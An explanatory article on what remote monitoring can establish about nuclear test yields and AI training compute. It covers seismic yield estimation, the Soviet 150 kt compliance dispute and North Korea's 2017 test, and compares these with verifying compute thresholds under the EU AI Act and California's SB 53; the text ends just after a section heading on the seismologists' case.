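# What remote monitoring can establish about nuclear test yields and AI training compute

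## What does it take to verify a limit from a distance?

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Some agreements set a numerical limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons (kt). Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases, and a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. Researchers have since proposed similar limits for artificial intelligence, which would cap the computation used to train a model. Verifying either limit requires measuring activity inside another country, often without that country's help.

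### The tasks of a monitor

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, divides the work of verifying a limit on nuclear testing into three tasks. Detection means recognizing that something has shaken the ground and locating the source. Identification means determining whether the source was a nuclear explosion rather than an earthquake, a quarry blast or a rockburst in a mine. Measurement means estimating the explosion's yield to compare it with the limit.

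A fourth task is attribution, or establishing who is responsible. This is easy when the source lies beneath a state's own test site, and the office, which dealt with Soviet tests on Soviet soil, did not list it. Attribution matters more for AI because a developer in one country can rent chips in another. The US Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

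Every monitoring system has a detection threshold, the smallest size at which it detects an event or a facility with a stated probability. A seismic network with a threshold of 1 kt at 90 percent would record about nine in ten explosions of 1 kt and a smaller share of weaker ones. The threshold for identification is always higher, because a seismologist needs a clearer signal to classify an event than to detect it. The practical limit is higher still, because a monitor must do both when a state may be trying to hide the signal. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the opportunities for hiding grow as the explosion gets smaller.

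Because measurements are uncertain, a monitor can miss a violation or raise a false alarm by mistaking lawful conduct for a breach. Suppose yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of 2, the figure the US Department of Defense gave the Senate in 1987. In 95 cases out of 100, the true yield then lies between half the estimate and twice the estimate. The monitor must choose an alarm line, an estimated yield above which it will allege a violation. The table shows how three choices would work out for a test at exactly the legal limit and for a test at double the limit.

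| Alarm line | Chance that a lawful 150 kt test sets off a false alarm | Chance of missing an unlawful 300 kt test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 50% | 2.5% |
| 212 kt | 16% | 16% |
| 300 kt | 2.5% | 50% |

The first and last rows follow from the Office of Technology Assessment's explanation of what a factor of 2 means, and the middle row comes from the same bell curve, drawn on a logarithmic scale. Moving the line makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely, so the monitor needs better measurements to reduce both.

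More tests also make violations easier to detect. With the line at 150 kt, two explosions of 300 kt have about 1 chance in 1,600 of both passing as lawful, and three have about 1 chance in 64,000 of all passing. But more tests increase the chance of a false alarm for a state that complies. With the line at 212 kt, three tests at exactly 150 kt have about a 41 percent chance of producing at least one.

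This multiplication holds only for random errors, which vary unpredictably from one estimate to the next. A systematic error shifts every estimate in the same direction, so more tests do not average it out, and a cheater who knew the direction could exploit it. The Cold War dispute over the 150 kt limit was largely about a systematic error.

### With and without the other side's help

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other technical systems, used without help from the state it is monitoring. Cooperative measures need that state's consent. For nuclear tests, national technical means include seismic stations outside the monitored country, satellite surveillance, air sampling for radioactive debris, and the interception of communications. Cooperative measures include seismic stations inside the monitored country, advance notice of large industrial blasts, inspections,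 and calibration explosions of known yield.

Cooperation helps with some verification tasks more than others. In the 1980s the US government favored a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the buried weapon. The expanding shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and the wave's speed gives the yield. The method requires foreign staff and equipment at the test site for each explosion. It could measure a declared test more precisely, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that it could not help find a clandestine one. The office judged that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union would help more with identification than with detection, since stations outside the country already detected very small explosions.

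*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction to AI. It lists ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs or data centers. Five count as national technical means: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, though the last is less obviously technical. Three require access for inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two would depend on rules requiring chips that report their own location or notify someone of unauthorized use. In arms control terms, these two are cooperative measures, like the inspections, because someone has to agree to build and install the chips.

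States monitor each other's weapons programs with or without a treaty. A treaty can make monitoring easier if the parties agree to exchange data and not to interfere with each other's sensors.

### What the test treaties forbid

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, in force since 10 October 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but leaves underground testing lawful. Because the treaty restricts where tests take place, a monitor who confirms a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere can call it a violation without knowing its yield.

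The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibits the United States and Russia, as the Soviet Union's successor, from conducting underground weapon tests above 150 kt. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes. The US Senate withheld its consent to ratification for years, partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet yields, but both governments considered themselves bound. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, joint experiments in which each side examined the other's measuring methods enabled ratification on 11 December 1990. The treaty remains in force. Its verification protocol combines national technical means with cooperative measures that depend on a test's planned yield: on-site inspection above 35 kt, and seismic and hydrodynamic measurement (the family of methods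 that includes CORRTEX) above 50 kt.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, military or civilian, in every environment. Under a total ban, measuring an explosion's yield matters much less legally, and verification depends almost entirely on detecting explosions and identifying them as nuclear. *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026) reports 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but the treaty is not in force because all 44 named states must ratify it, and nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, The Korea Times, 2026).

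A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has a weaker duty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not become a party. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT") notes that the first Trump administration declared it would not seek ratification, so it is debatable how far this duty still binds the United States.

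The treaty's monitoring network operates even though the treaty has not entered into force. Robert Floyd, who heads the preparatory organization in Vienna, told Черненко in a Russian-language interview, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, that more than 90 percent of the 337 planned facilities are ready. He said 32 of the 337 are on Russian territory and that Russia sends the data from its stations to Vienna. Floyd's organization has rehearsed an on-site inspection in Namibia with about 250 experts, but no one can invoke a real inspection until the treaty is in force.

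### Training compute and the laws that refer to it

A present-day AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training means finding good values for them. A computer feeds the model a piece of data, compares the model's output with the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text or images. These steps are all arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the model. FLOP/s is the rate at which chips perform these operations. A developer can reach the same total with many chips in a short time or with fewer chips in a longer one. An outsider cannot observe the total directly and has to work it out from the number of chips, their speed and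 the hours they ran.

Counting the arithmetic used to train a model is a practical substitute for measuring what the model can do, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Nobody can yet inspect a model's inner workings well enough to prove its properties to another party, but computing hardware is physical, countable and in the hands of few companies, and the most capable models need a great deal of it.

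Two laws already set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which developers take on legal duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimated that training compute had doubled roughly every six months over the preceding decade. At that pace, it takes only about 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the difference between the two thresholds.

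Neither law forbids exceeding its threshold, and both rely initially on the developer's own count. European officials can demand documents, but no instrument in a data center reports a FLOP total to them or to California's regulators. The UN Scientific Advisory Board held that such self-reporting does not replace external verification. One remedy it discussed is for companies that rent out computing power to confirm, before granting access for a large run, that the developer has notified the authorities.

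As of December 2026, no international agreement is publicly known to limit training compute. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. In September 2026 their leaders agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding concerns the use of AI, with no mention of a compute limit. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included it.

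Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called on companies to accept common limits on development, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He named no figure, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity would be hard to monitor from a distance, because measuring it requires running the model.

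### A moment and a season

A nuclear test lasts less than a second, but its seismic waves cross the globe within about twenty minutes, and instruments can record them without being aimed at the site. Few lawful activities resemble a test, at least above a certain size. The Office of Technology Assessment found that industrial explosions of 1 to 10 kt occurred less than once a year.

A large training run occupies its equipment for weeks or months, and the same equipment has lawful uses, such as inference (running finished models for users). *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint that favors a pause on training, argues that the long duration helps the monitor. It estimates that a run well beyond the scale of current leading models would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The evader would have to convince the world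 for all that time that the chips were doing something else, such as inference. The article concedes that a small model trained on a single computer may be impossible to detect.

Their argument is strongest for detection, because a building full of chips stays in place and a monitor can observe it repeatedly. It is weaker for identification, because large-scale inference is an ordinary business and therefore a plausible cover story. It is also weaker for measurement, because a nuclear test reveals its yield in a single signal, while training compute accumulates with no visible sign when the total passes 10^26 FLOP. A seismologist can return to a recording years later, but a monitor who first learns of a data center in the third week of a run cannot count the earlier FLOP unless someone kept records of what the chips were doing.

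## How is the yield of an underground nuclear test estimated?

A seismic recording of a nuclear test shows how far the ground moved at one station, often by only a few millionths of a millimeter. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, analysts estimate the yield by calculating a magnitude from the recordings, correcting it for the geology of the test site, and converting the result into kilotons. The correction for geology has caused the most dispute.

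### From ground motion to magnitude

An underground explosion drives a shock wave outward through the rock. As the shock weakens, it turns into ordinary seismic waves. The fastest are P waves, which alternately compress and stretch the rock and travel through the Earth's interior. Seismologists use them to calculate body-wave magnitude (mb), the usual measure of a test's seismic size:

mb = log10(A/T) + B

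Here A is the size of the largest swing in the first few seconds of the P wave, in nanometers. T is the duration of one cycle in seconds, typically 0.5 to 1.5. B corrects for how much the wave weakens with distance. *Statistical Study of Soviet Nuclear Explosions* (Jih, Wagner and Shumway, 1993) gives a sample calculation for a wave of 7.3 nanometers with a cycle of 0.9 seconds. The logarithm of 7.3/0.9 is 0.909 and B is 3.765, so the magnitude is 4.674. Because the scale is logarithmic, a wave ten times larger would have a magnitude one unit higher.

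A magnitude measured at a single station is a poor guide to yield. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that single-station magnitudes typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 units. Rock layers under a station can amplify the seismic waves, and deeper irregularities focus or scatter them. Analysts can work out each station's consistent error from many past events, and subtracting it reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 to 0.15. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) puts the corrected figure higher, at 0.20 to 0.25.

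Analysts then average the readings from a network of stations. If the remaining errors are independent, averaging 25 stations with a scatter of 0.15 reduces the uncertainty to about 0.03. Focusing near the explosion is harder to remove because it can raise or lower the readings across a whole continent. Averaging helps only when the stations surround the test site at different distances and in different directions.

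Missing readings can also bias the average magnitude. A weak explosion may register only at the stations that receive it well, which makes the average too high. A strong one may drive some instruments off the scale, and leaving those readings out makes the average too low. Jih and colleagues therefore kept all their readings, which comprised 16,716 usable signals, 10,055 cases in which noise hid the signal, and 2,004 in which the instrument had reached its limit. A noise reading sets an upper limit on the magnitude at that station, and an off-scale reading sets a lower limit. Their program found the magnitude that best fitted the whole set.

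### Surface waves and Lg waves

Two other kinds of wave provide a check on mb. One is the Rayleigh wave, which travels along the Earth's surface. Seismologists measure its amplitude at a period near 20 seconds and calculate the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, with a formula of the same form as the one for mb. Rayleigh waves pass above most of the deep structure that disturbs P waves, but explosions produce only small ones. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, stations more than 2,000 km away may not detect them from explosions below about 50 kt.

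Natural stress in the rock also disturbs surface waves. Evernden and Marsh described an explosion as leaving a ball of shattered rock with no strength, which the stressed rock around it shifts to adjust to. This shift, called tectonic release, radiates waves like those of a small earthquake, which add to or subtract from the explosion's own. Strong Love waves, which are surface waves that shake the ground sideways, indicate tectonic release because a pure explosion should not generate them. Analysts can then calculate a seismic moment, an estimate of the outward force at the source with the earthquake-like part removed. Even so, Evernden and Marsh thought that strong tectonic release could leave Ms uncertain by 0.1 units.

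Later work suggests that surface waves are less reliable for estimating yield than they had seemed. In *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020) reanalyzed Soviet tests in Kazakhstan and inferred that shallow explosions push harder vertically than horizontally, with the difference shrinking as explosions get deeper relative to their size. Burial depth therefore also affects the surface waves, and in their abstract they refer to the "low quality" of yields inferred from Ms.

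The third option is to use Lg waves, which consist of many short-period surface waves traveling together through the continental crust at about 3.5 km per second. Large explosions can produce visible Lg waves up to 5,000 km away across old, stable continents. *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* (1989), from the Norwegian seismic observatory NORSAR, explains that Lg waves spread fairly evenly in all directions and do not pass through the upper mantle, the hot rock below the crust that focuses and absorbs P waves. A few stations can therefore replace a global network.

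NORSAR's analysts averaged the Lg signal over time, over a band of frequencies and across an array of up to 42 working sensors. For strong signals the result was repeatable to better than 0.01 magnitude units, but according to the report, unknown geology near the explosion could still shift the estimate. Because the array lies more than 4,000 km from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, it gave reliable Lg magnitudes only for explosions above roughly 30 to 40 kt.

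Soviet scientists published some yields later in 1989, which allowed a small test of the method. NORSAR (1989) compared how closely each kind of magnitude followed the published yields of four explosions of 90 to 165 kt. The Lg magnitudes scattered around a straight line by 0.028 units and the mb magnitudes by 0.069, equivalent to yield errors of about 7 and 19 percent. Four explosions are too few for a firm conclusion, and one of them needed an adjustment because its Lg waves overlapped with those from a smaller test at a neighboring site a few seconds earlier.

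### From magnitude to kilotons

Explosions of known yield at one test site fall close to a straight line on a graph of magnitude against the logarithm of yield:

mb = a + b log10(Y)

Y is the yield in kilotons, a is the magnitude on the line at 1 kt, and b is the increase in magnitude for each tenfold increase in yield. Solving for yield gives Y = 10^((mb − a)/b).

Jih and colleagues quote two such relations, which they credit to the seismologist J. R. Murphy. One is for the US test site in Nevada and the other for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan:

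Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y)

Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)

Suppose a seismic network measures a magnitude of 6.1. On the Nevada line, (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, which gives a yield of 10^2.69, or about 490 kt. On the Semipalatinsk line, (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, which gives 10^2.2, or about 160 kt. The same signal could indicate a gross violation of a 150 kt limit or a test close to the limit, depending on which site the analyst assumes. The table gives the same calculation for other magnitudes.

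| Magnitude (mb) | Yield on the Nevada line | Yield on the Semipalatinsk line |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 158 kt | 46 kt |
| 5.9 | 278 kt | 86 kt |
| 6.1 | 491 kt | 158 kt |
| 6.3 | 868 kt | 293 kt |

Other researchers' lines give similar yields. For magnitude 6.1, the lines that Jih and colleagues fitted to their own magnitudes give about 415 kt for Nevada and 155 kt for Semipalatinsk, and Evernden and Marsh's Nevada formula gives about 470 kt. The two Nevada lines that give 415 and 490 kt are only 0.05 to 0.06 magnitude units apart.

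Small differences in magnitude matter because an error of e units multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(e/b). With b at 0.75, an error of 0.1 changes the estimate by a factor of 1.36, an error of 0.2 by 1.85, and an error of 0.35 by 2.9.

### The hot rock under Nevada

Magnitude-yield bias is the difference in magnitude between explosions of equal yield at two test sites. On the two lines above, a 150 kt explosion has a magnitude of 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 at Semipalatinsk, a bias of 0.40. At 10 kt the bias is 0.47, because the lines have different slopes. A single correction, such as the US government applied in the 1980s, therefore cannot be exact at every yield.

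The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the bias to temperature. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs more of a P wave's energy. The mantle beneath the Soviet sites is cooler and lets more of the wave through. An analyst who uses data from Nevada tests to estimate the yield of a Soviet test will therefore overestimate it.

In the standard description of absorption, a wave's amplitude shrinks by the factor exp(−π f t*), where f is the frequency in cycles per second and t* (read "t-star") is the total absorption along the path, expressed in seconds. For P waves of one cycle per second, a difference of about a quarter of a second in t* is enough to cause a bias of 0.35. Waves of higher frequency lose more amplitude. The 20-second surface waves lose very little because their frequency is 20 times lower and they mostly travel above the hot zone.

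The evidence for hot rock is independent of any estimate of Soviet yields. Heat flow from the ground in the western United States is higher than normal, and the rock's electrical conductivity also suggests that it is hot. P waves passing under Nevada lose much of their high-frequency content. According to Evernden and Marsh, P waves just below the crust travel at 7.9 km per second there, compared with 8.2 to 8.3 at the Soviet sites.

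Estimating the size of the bias is harder. One method compares P waves with surface waves from the same explosions. Evernden and Marsh, who were arguing that the Soviet Union had kept to the treaty limit, applied it to 33 Soviet tests. Yields calculated from P waves (mb) on a Nevada line were three to four times those calculated from surface waves (Ms). The two agreed if the bias was 0.45 for Semipalatinsk and 0.35 for the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter in a NATO volume on test-ban monitoring, recounts that comparisons of western and eastern US stations gave only 0.1 to 0.3. Estimates of 0.3 to 0.4 were widely accepted after Otto Nuttli's studies of Lg waves, which pointed to about 0.35 for Semipalatinsk. Jih and colleagues also found 0.35 for explosions between 100 and 150 kt.

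The better estimates for Semipalatinsk thus range from 0.35 to 0.45. On a Nevada line, that difference of 0.1 changes every yield estimate by a third. How the US government chose its value, and what it inferred about Soviet conduct, became subjects of political dispute.

### Depth, rock and calibration shots

Explosions of equal yield can produce different magnitudes even within one test site. NORSAR compared mb with Lg magnitudes across Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the Soviet Union held its largest tests after 1976. For the same Lg magnitude, explosions in the southwest had mb values 0.15 units higher than those in the northeast. Using the relations between mb and yield that NORSAR derived for each area, an mb of 6.1 corresponds to about 140 kt in the southwest, which is below the treaty limit, and about 205 kt in the northeast, which is above it.

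Jih and colleagues later put the difference at 0.07. They suspected that uneven station coverage had enlarged the earlier figure, because European stations dominated the data. They attributed most of the remaining difference to the ground in the northeast, where thicker loose sediment covers the granite and can complicate the P wave and lower its peak.

Depth matters because part of the P wave travels up to the surface and reflects back down behind the direct wave. This echo, known as pP, arrives a fraction of a second after the direct wave and interferes with it. The delay depends on the depth of the explosion and the speed of the waves in the rock above. Tests that break through the surface show how much the echo can affect yield estimates. In January 1965, the Soviet Union dug a reservoir at Shagan River with a nuclear explosion. Jih and colleagues estimated the explosion's yield at 84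 kt from the largest swing of the P wave, but at 119 kt from the first upward motion, which arrives before the echo. Published estimates based on the crater's dimensions, 111 and 120 kt, support the higher figure.

The surest way to correct for uncertain geology is a calibration shot, an explosion whose yield the monitor knows or can measure independently. The monitor records it at the usual stations and estimates the yields of other tests by comparison. Most effects of the path and the site cancel, because both signals have passed through the same rock. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a calibration is valid only where the geology is similar, so a large or varied test site needs several shots. It therefore recommended that a treaty forbid testing outside designated, calibrated sites.

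Any error in the reference yield carries over to every other estimate. In 1989 NORSAR had only the 1965 reservoir explosion to calibrate its scale, and it took that explosion's yield to be 111 kt. If the true yield were 10 percent higher, all of NORSAR's other estimates would need to be raised by 10 percent.

By the early 1990s analysts had more data, and Jih and colleagues fitted their Semipalatinsk line to 19 explosions with stated yields between 2 and 165 kt. The line reproduces all 19 yields to within a factor of 1.5. The largest discrepancy is for a 1966 test with a stated yield of 125 kt, for which the line gives 187 kt. This agreement somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the same explosions determined the line and because Jih and colleagues left out a 20th, a 4 kt test for which the line gives about 1 kt. They also suspected that the Soviet figures were partly rounded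 and might in some cases be planned yields.

### How large the errors are

The Office of Technology Assessment gave each method a 95 percent uncertainty factor, the same kind of measure as the Defense Department's factor of 2. The table applies these 1988 figures to an estimate of 150 kt.

| Site and method | Uncertainty factor | Range around 150 kt |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, P waves only | 1.45 | 103–218 kt |
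| Nevada, Lg waves only | 1.74 | 86–261 kt |
| Nevada, seismic moment only | 2.13 | 70–320 kt |
| Nevada, all three combined | 1.33 | 113–200 kt |
| Semipalatinsk, combined, without calibration | 1.5–1.6 | 94–240 kt (at 1.6) |
| Semipalatinsk, combined, with calibration | 1.3 | 115–195 kt |

Combining the methods helps because their random errors are largely independent. An explosion that happens to give a high P-wave reading won't necessarily give a high Lg reading. The textbook rule for independent errors, which weights each method by its precision, combines the individual factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13 into the 1.33 in the table.

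In the Nevada figures, Lg waves rank below P waves for estimating yield, while NORSAR's data from four Soviet explosions suggest the reverse. Both results can be true because the ranking depends on the site and on how the analyst measures the waves. NORSAR averaged over dozens of sensors, which is a more refined technique than reading single stations.

Uncertainty about the bias raises the error factor from 1.3 to 1.5 or 1.6. If this uncertainty combines with the random error by the same rule, it alone amounts to a factor of 1.3 to 1.45, or about 0.1 magnitude units. Published estimates of the bias differ by the same amount. Because this error is systematic, calibration is the way to reduce it.

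These figures apply to explosions above 50 kt at known test sites. For smaller ones, Lg and surface waves may not reach distant stations, so the monitor needs stations inside the country to get the same accuracy. Below 10 kt, small variations in the surrounding rock may make estimates inherently less certain. Some error would remain even with perfect seismology. Radiochemical analysis of the debris, the standard by which weapons laboratories judge other methods, is itself accurate only to about 10 percent. The definition of yield is also slightly loose, because a kiloton is a trillion calories of promptly released energy and there was no agreed definition of "promptly."

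### North Korea's 2017 test

North Korea carried out six declared tests under the same mountain between 2006 and 2017. Monitors have no test of known yield there to calibrate against, so each estimate of absolute yield depends on assumptions about the depth of the explosion and the rock around it.

The last test, on 3 September 2017, was by far the largest. The US National Earthquake Information Center gave it a magnitude of 6.3. That corresponds to about 290 kt on the Semipalatinsk line above and about 870 kt on the Nevada line, but neither line was made for North Korea. A magnitude 0.2 lower, which a different set of stations or corrections could produce, would reduce the Semipalatinsk figure to 160 kt.

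In *Yield estimate (230 kt) for a Mueller-Murphy model*, Chaves, Lay and Voytan (2018) used a set of equations that predicts an explosion's seismic signal from its yield, its depth and the surrounding rock. They looked for the values that best reproduced the P waves at distant stations and estimated a yield of 230 kt, plus or minus 50. That range holds only if the explosion was 750 m deep, extensive damage to the rock above it delayed the echo from the surface, and t* is between 0.75 and 0.81 seconds.

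Depth is hard to confirm from outside. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021), a study of possible aftershocks of the 2013 and 2016 tests, notes that satellite images show a possible tunnel entrance but not the tunnels behind it. Seismologists can determine the horizontal distances between the North Korean tests quite well, but these reveal little about depth. Topography offers a rough check. The ridge stands 776 to 800 m above the western entrance, according to Voytan, Lay and colleagues (2019), so a roughly level tunnel under the summit would be about as deep as the model assumes.

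Researchers can make a yield estimate less dependent on depth by using higher frequencies. Chaves and colleagues found that the surface echo has little influence above 4 cycles per second. But absorption matters more at those frequencies. The uncertainty of 0.03 seconds in t* changes the expected amplitude by about 10 percent at one cycle per second and by 46 percent at four.

The relative sizes of the six tests are easier to establish because stations in South Korea and China recorded all of them along nearly the same paths. *Relative Seismic Source Scaling of Pn Phases*, a conference abstract, describes dividing one test's signal by another's, which removes most of the effects of path and station. A search then finds the combinations of yield and depth that fit the ratios, under either of two models of how an explosion generates waves. Voytan and colleagues used related comparisons to estimate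 the yields and depths of all six tests.

Thorne Lay, one of the seismologists involved, said in AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* that North Korea's test yields rose from around 1 kt in 2006 to around 20 kt in 2016, then jumped to "250-ish kilotons" in 2017. UC Santa Cruz's *2017 North Korean nuclear test was order of magnitude larger* places the 2017 figure at the high end of earlier estimates.

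The tenfold jump is well established, because no plausible error in depth or absorption would remove it. The absolute yield is less certain than the estimate of 230 ± 50 kt implies. If the 1988 uncertainty factor of 1.6 for an uncalibrated Soviet site is a fair guide, the true yield could be anywhere from about 145 to 370 kt. One explosion in the same mountain with an independently measured yield would narrow that range. It would also improve the estimates for the earlier tests, because seismologists could compare the old recordings with the new one.

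## Did the Soviet Union exceed the 150-kiloton limit?

From the late 1970s until 1990, US officials repeatedly alleged that the Soviet Union was testing above the 150 kt limit. Many seismologists who studied the same explosions concluded that the Soviet Union was complying. Much of the disagreement was about the size of the magnitude-yield bias between Nevada and Semipalatinsk.

### How the leaders chose 150 kilotons

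American and Soviet negotiators wrote the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in 1974, in about five weeks. They left the limit blank for President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to settle at their summit in July. The Soviet weapons and defense ministries had wanted a quota of tests at each size, starting with one or two above a megaton (1,000 kt) and three or four of 500 kt. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that he and his colleagues on the Soviet delegation set this idea aside, partly because it would have required complex monitoring that Moscow was not ready to accept.

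Accounts of the final bargaining differ. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kt and that Nixon offered 100 kt in Moscow. Before the Soviet side answered, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150 kt, and he raised the offer. Kissinger's former deputy, William Hyland, told Timerbaev in 1984 that the US military had asked for 600 kt and that Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had settled on 200 kt. According to Hyland, Nixon then asked for 150 kt, and Brezhnev accepted over Gromyko's objection.

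Neither account involves verification. Van der Vink and Paine note that foreign seismic stations could have monitored a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kt. They think the United States chose 150 kt mainly because that limit interfered least with the US weapons program.

The limit was still a real constraint. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft, who was deputy head of the US delegation, counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above 150 kt between 1972 and 1976. But the treaty was not to take effect until 31 March 1976, so both sides had nearly two years after signing it to finish testing larger warheads. They also recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because weapon designers could not predict yields exactly.

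### Calibration data that waited for ratification

The negotiators knew that geology would distort seismic estimates of yield. Under the treaty's original protocol, each side would describe the geology of its test sites and give the yields, depths and locations of two explosions in each geologically distinct area. Each explosion had to be at least 15 kt and as close to 150 kt as possible, so the other side would have had known yields near the limit to calibrate its estimates.

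The exchange was due only when the two governments ratified the treaty. President Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban instead. The Reagan administration then refused to ratify it until the Soviet Union accepted better verification. As a result, the United States was checking Soviet compliance with the limit without the data the negotiators had intended for that purpose. The exchange took place in June 1988.

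Critics of the treaty doubted that the data would have helped. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, argued that Soviet officials could supply false yields and that nobody could check them. In principle, a state could declare a 150 kt calibration shot as 100 kt, and a later test of 225 kt would then appear to comply. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many experts questioned the value of such data without independent confirmation.

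### The correction of 1977

The Air Force Technical Applications Center runs the US seismic network that monitors test bans. The center began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kt as soon as the limit took effect in 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. By early 1985 the United States had sent the Soviet Union 13 inquiries about suspected breaches and had received eight about its own tests, according to a document that Timerbaev kept.

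Evidence of the bias was already a decade old. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80 kt device called Longshot in Alaska, where the deep rock absorbs less of a seismic wave than the deep rock under Nevada does. The formula based on Nevada tests gave a yield of 300 kt, which was 3.75 times the actual yield.

In 1977 the center's scientific advisers unanimously agreed that estimates of Soviet yields needed a correction. The government adopted a bias of 0.2 magnitude units. Evernden and Marsh say that the evidence available at the time supported at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk, and that officials never explained why they chose 0.2. Van der Vink and Paine say the advisers were deliberately cautious because they wanted to be sure not to underestimate a Soviet test. As a result, lawful tests near the limit could look like violations.

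The largest Soviet tests just after the limit took effect had a magnitude of about 5.8. In the following years the maximum rose to 6.2. The table converts both magnitudes into yields using Evernden and Marsh's Nevada formula, after subtracting different values for the bias.

| Bias subtracted | Yield at magnitude 5.8 | Yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 kt | 630 kt |
| 0.2 (official value from 1977) | 110 kt | 355 kt |
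| 0.35 | 73 kt | 230 kt |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh's value for Semipalatinsk) | 55 kt | 173 kt |

With the official correction, the early tests fell below the 150-kiloton limit, but the later ones appeared to be more than twice that size.

### The charge of cheating

The Heritage Foundation accepted that absolute yields were uncertain, so it compared tests at the same site, because their seismic waves pass through the same rock. It calculated that the Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those between 1976 and 1978. If the earlier tests had been near 150 kt, the later ones must have been near 300 kt. If the later tests were lawful, the Soviet Union must have spent almost three years testing at less than half the limit, which the foundation found hard to believe.

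It counted 15 tests since 1978 that appeared to be well above 150 kt and argued that new missile warheads gave the Soviet Union a strong motive to test at high yields. It said the Carter administration had already excused one set of violations by cutting the yield estimates in half. To excuse the later tests as well, the total error would have to be nearly a factor of four.

The comparison between tests correctly showed that Soviet yields had risen, but it could not show whether they had risen to the limit or far beyond it, because that depended on the bias. A total error by a factor of nearly four was also plausible, since the Nevada formula had been wrong by almost that much for Longshot. Later estimates support the explanation the foundation found incredible. Lynn Sykes, a Columbia University seismologist who had advised the US delegation in 1974, calculated in *Yields of Underground Nuclear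 Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (1991) that the Soviet Union held no test above 120 kt at Shagan River between the start of the limit and June 1979.

The Reagan administration sided with the critics. Its March 1987 report to Congress stated that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency repeated the finding in June 1988. When members of Congress asked why, he replied that the United States called a violation likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. An estimate too imprecise to rule out a violation does not by itself make one likely, and Van der Vink and Paine object that he was treating uncertainty as evidence of guilt.

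### The seismologists' case

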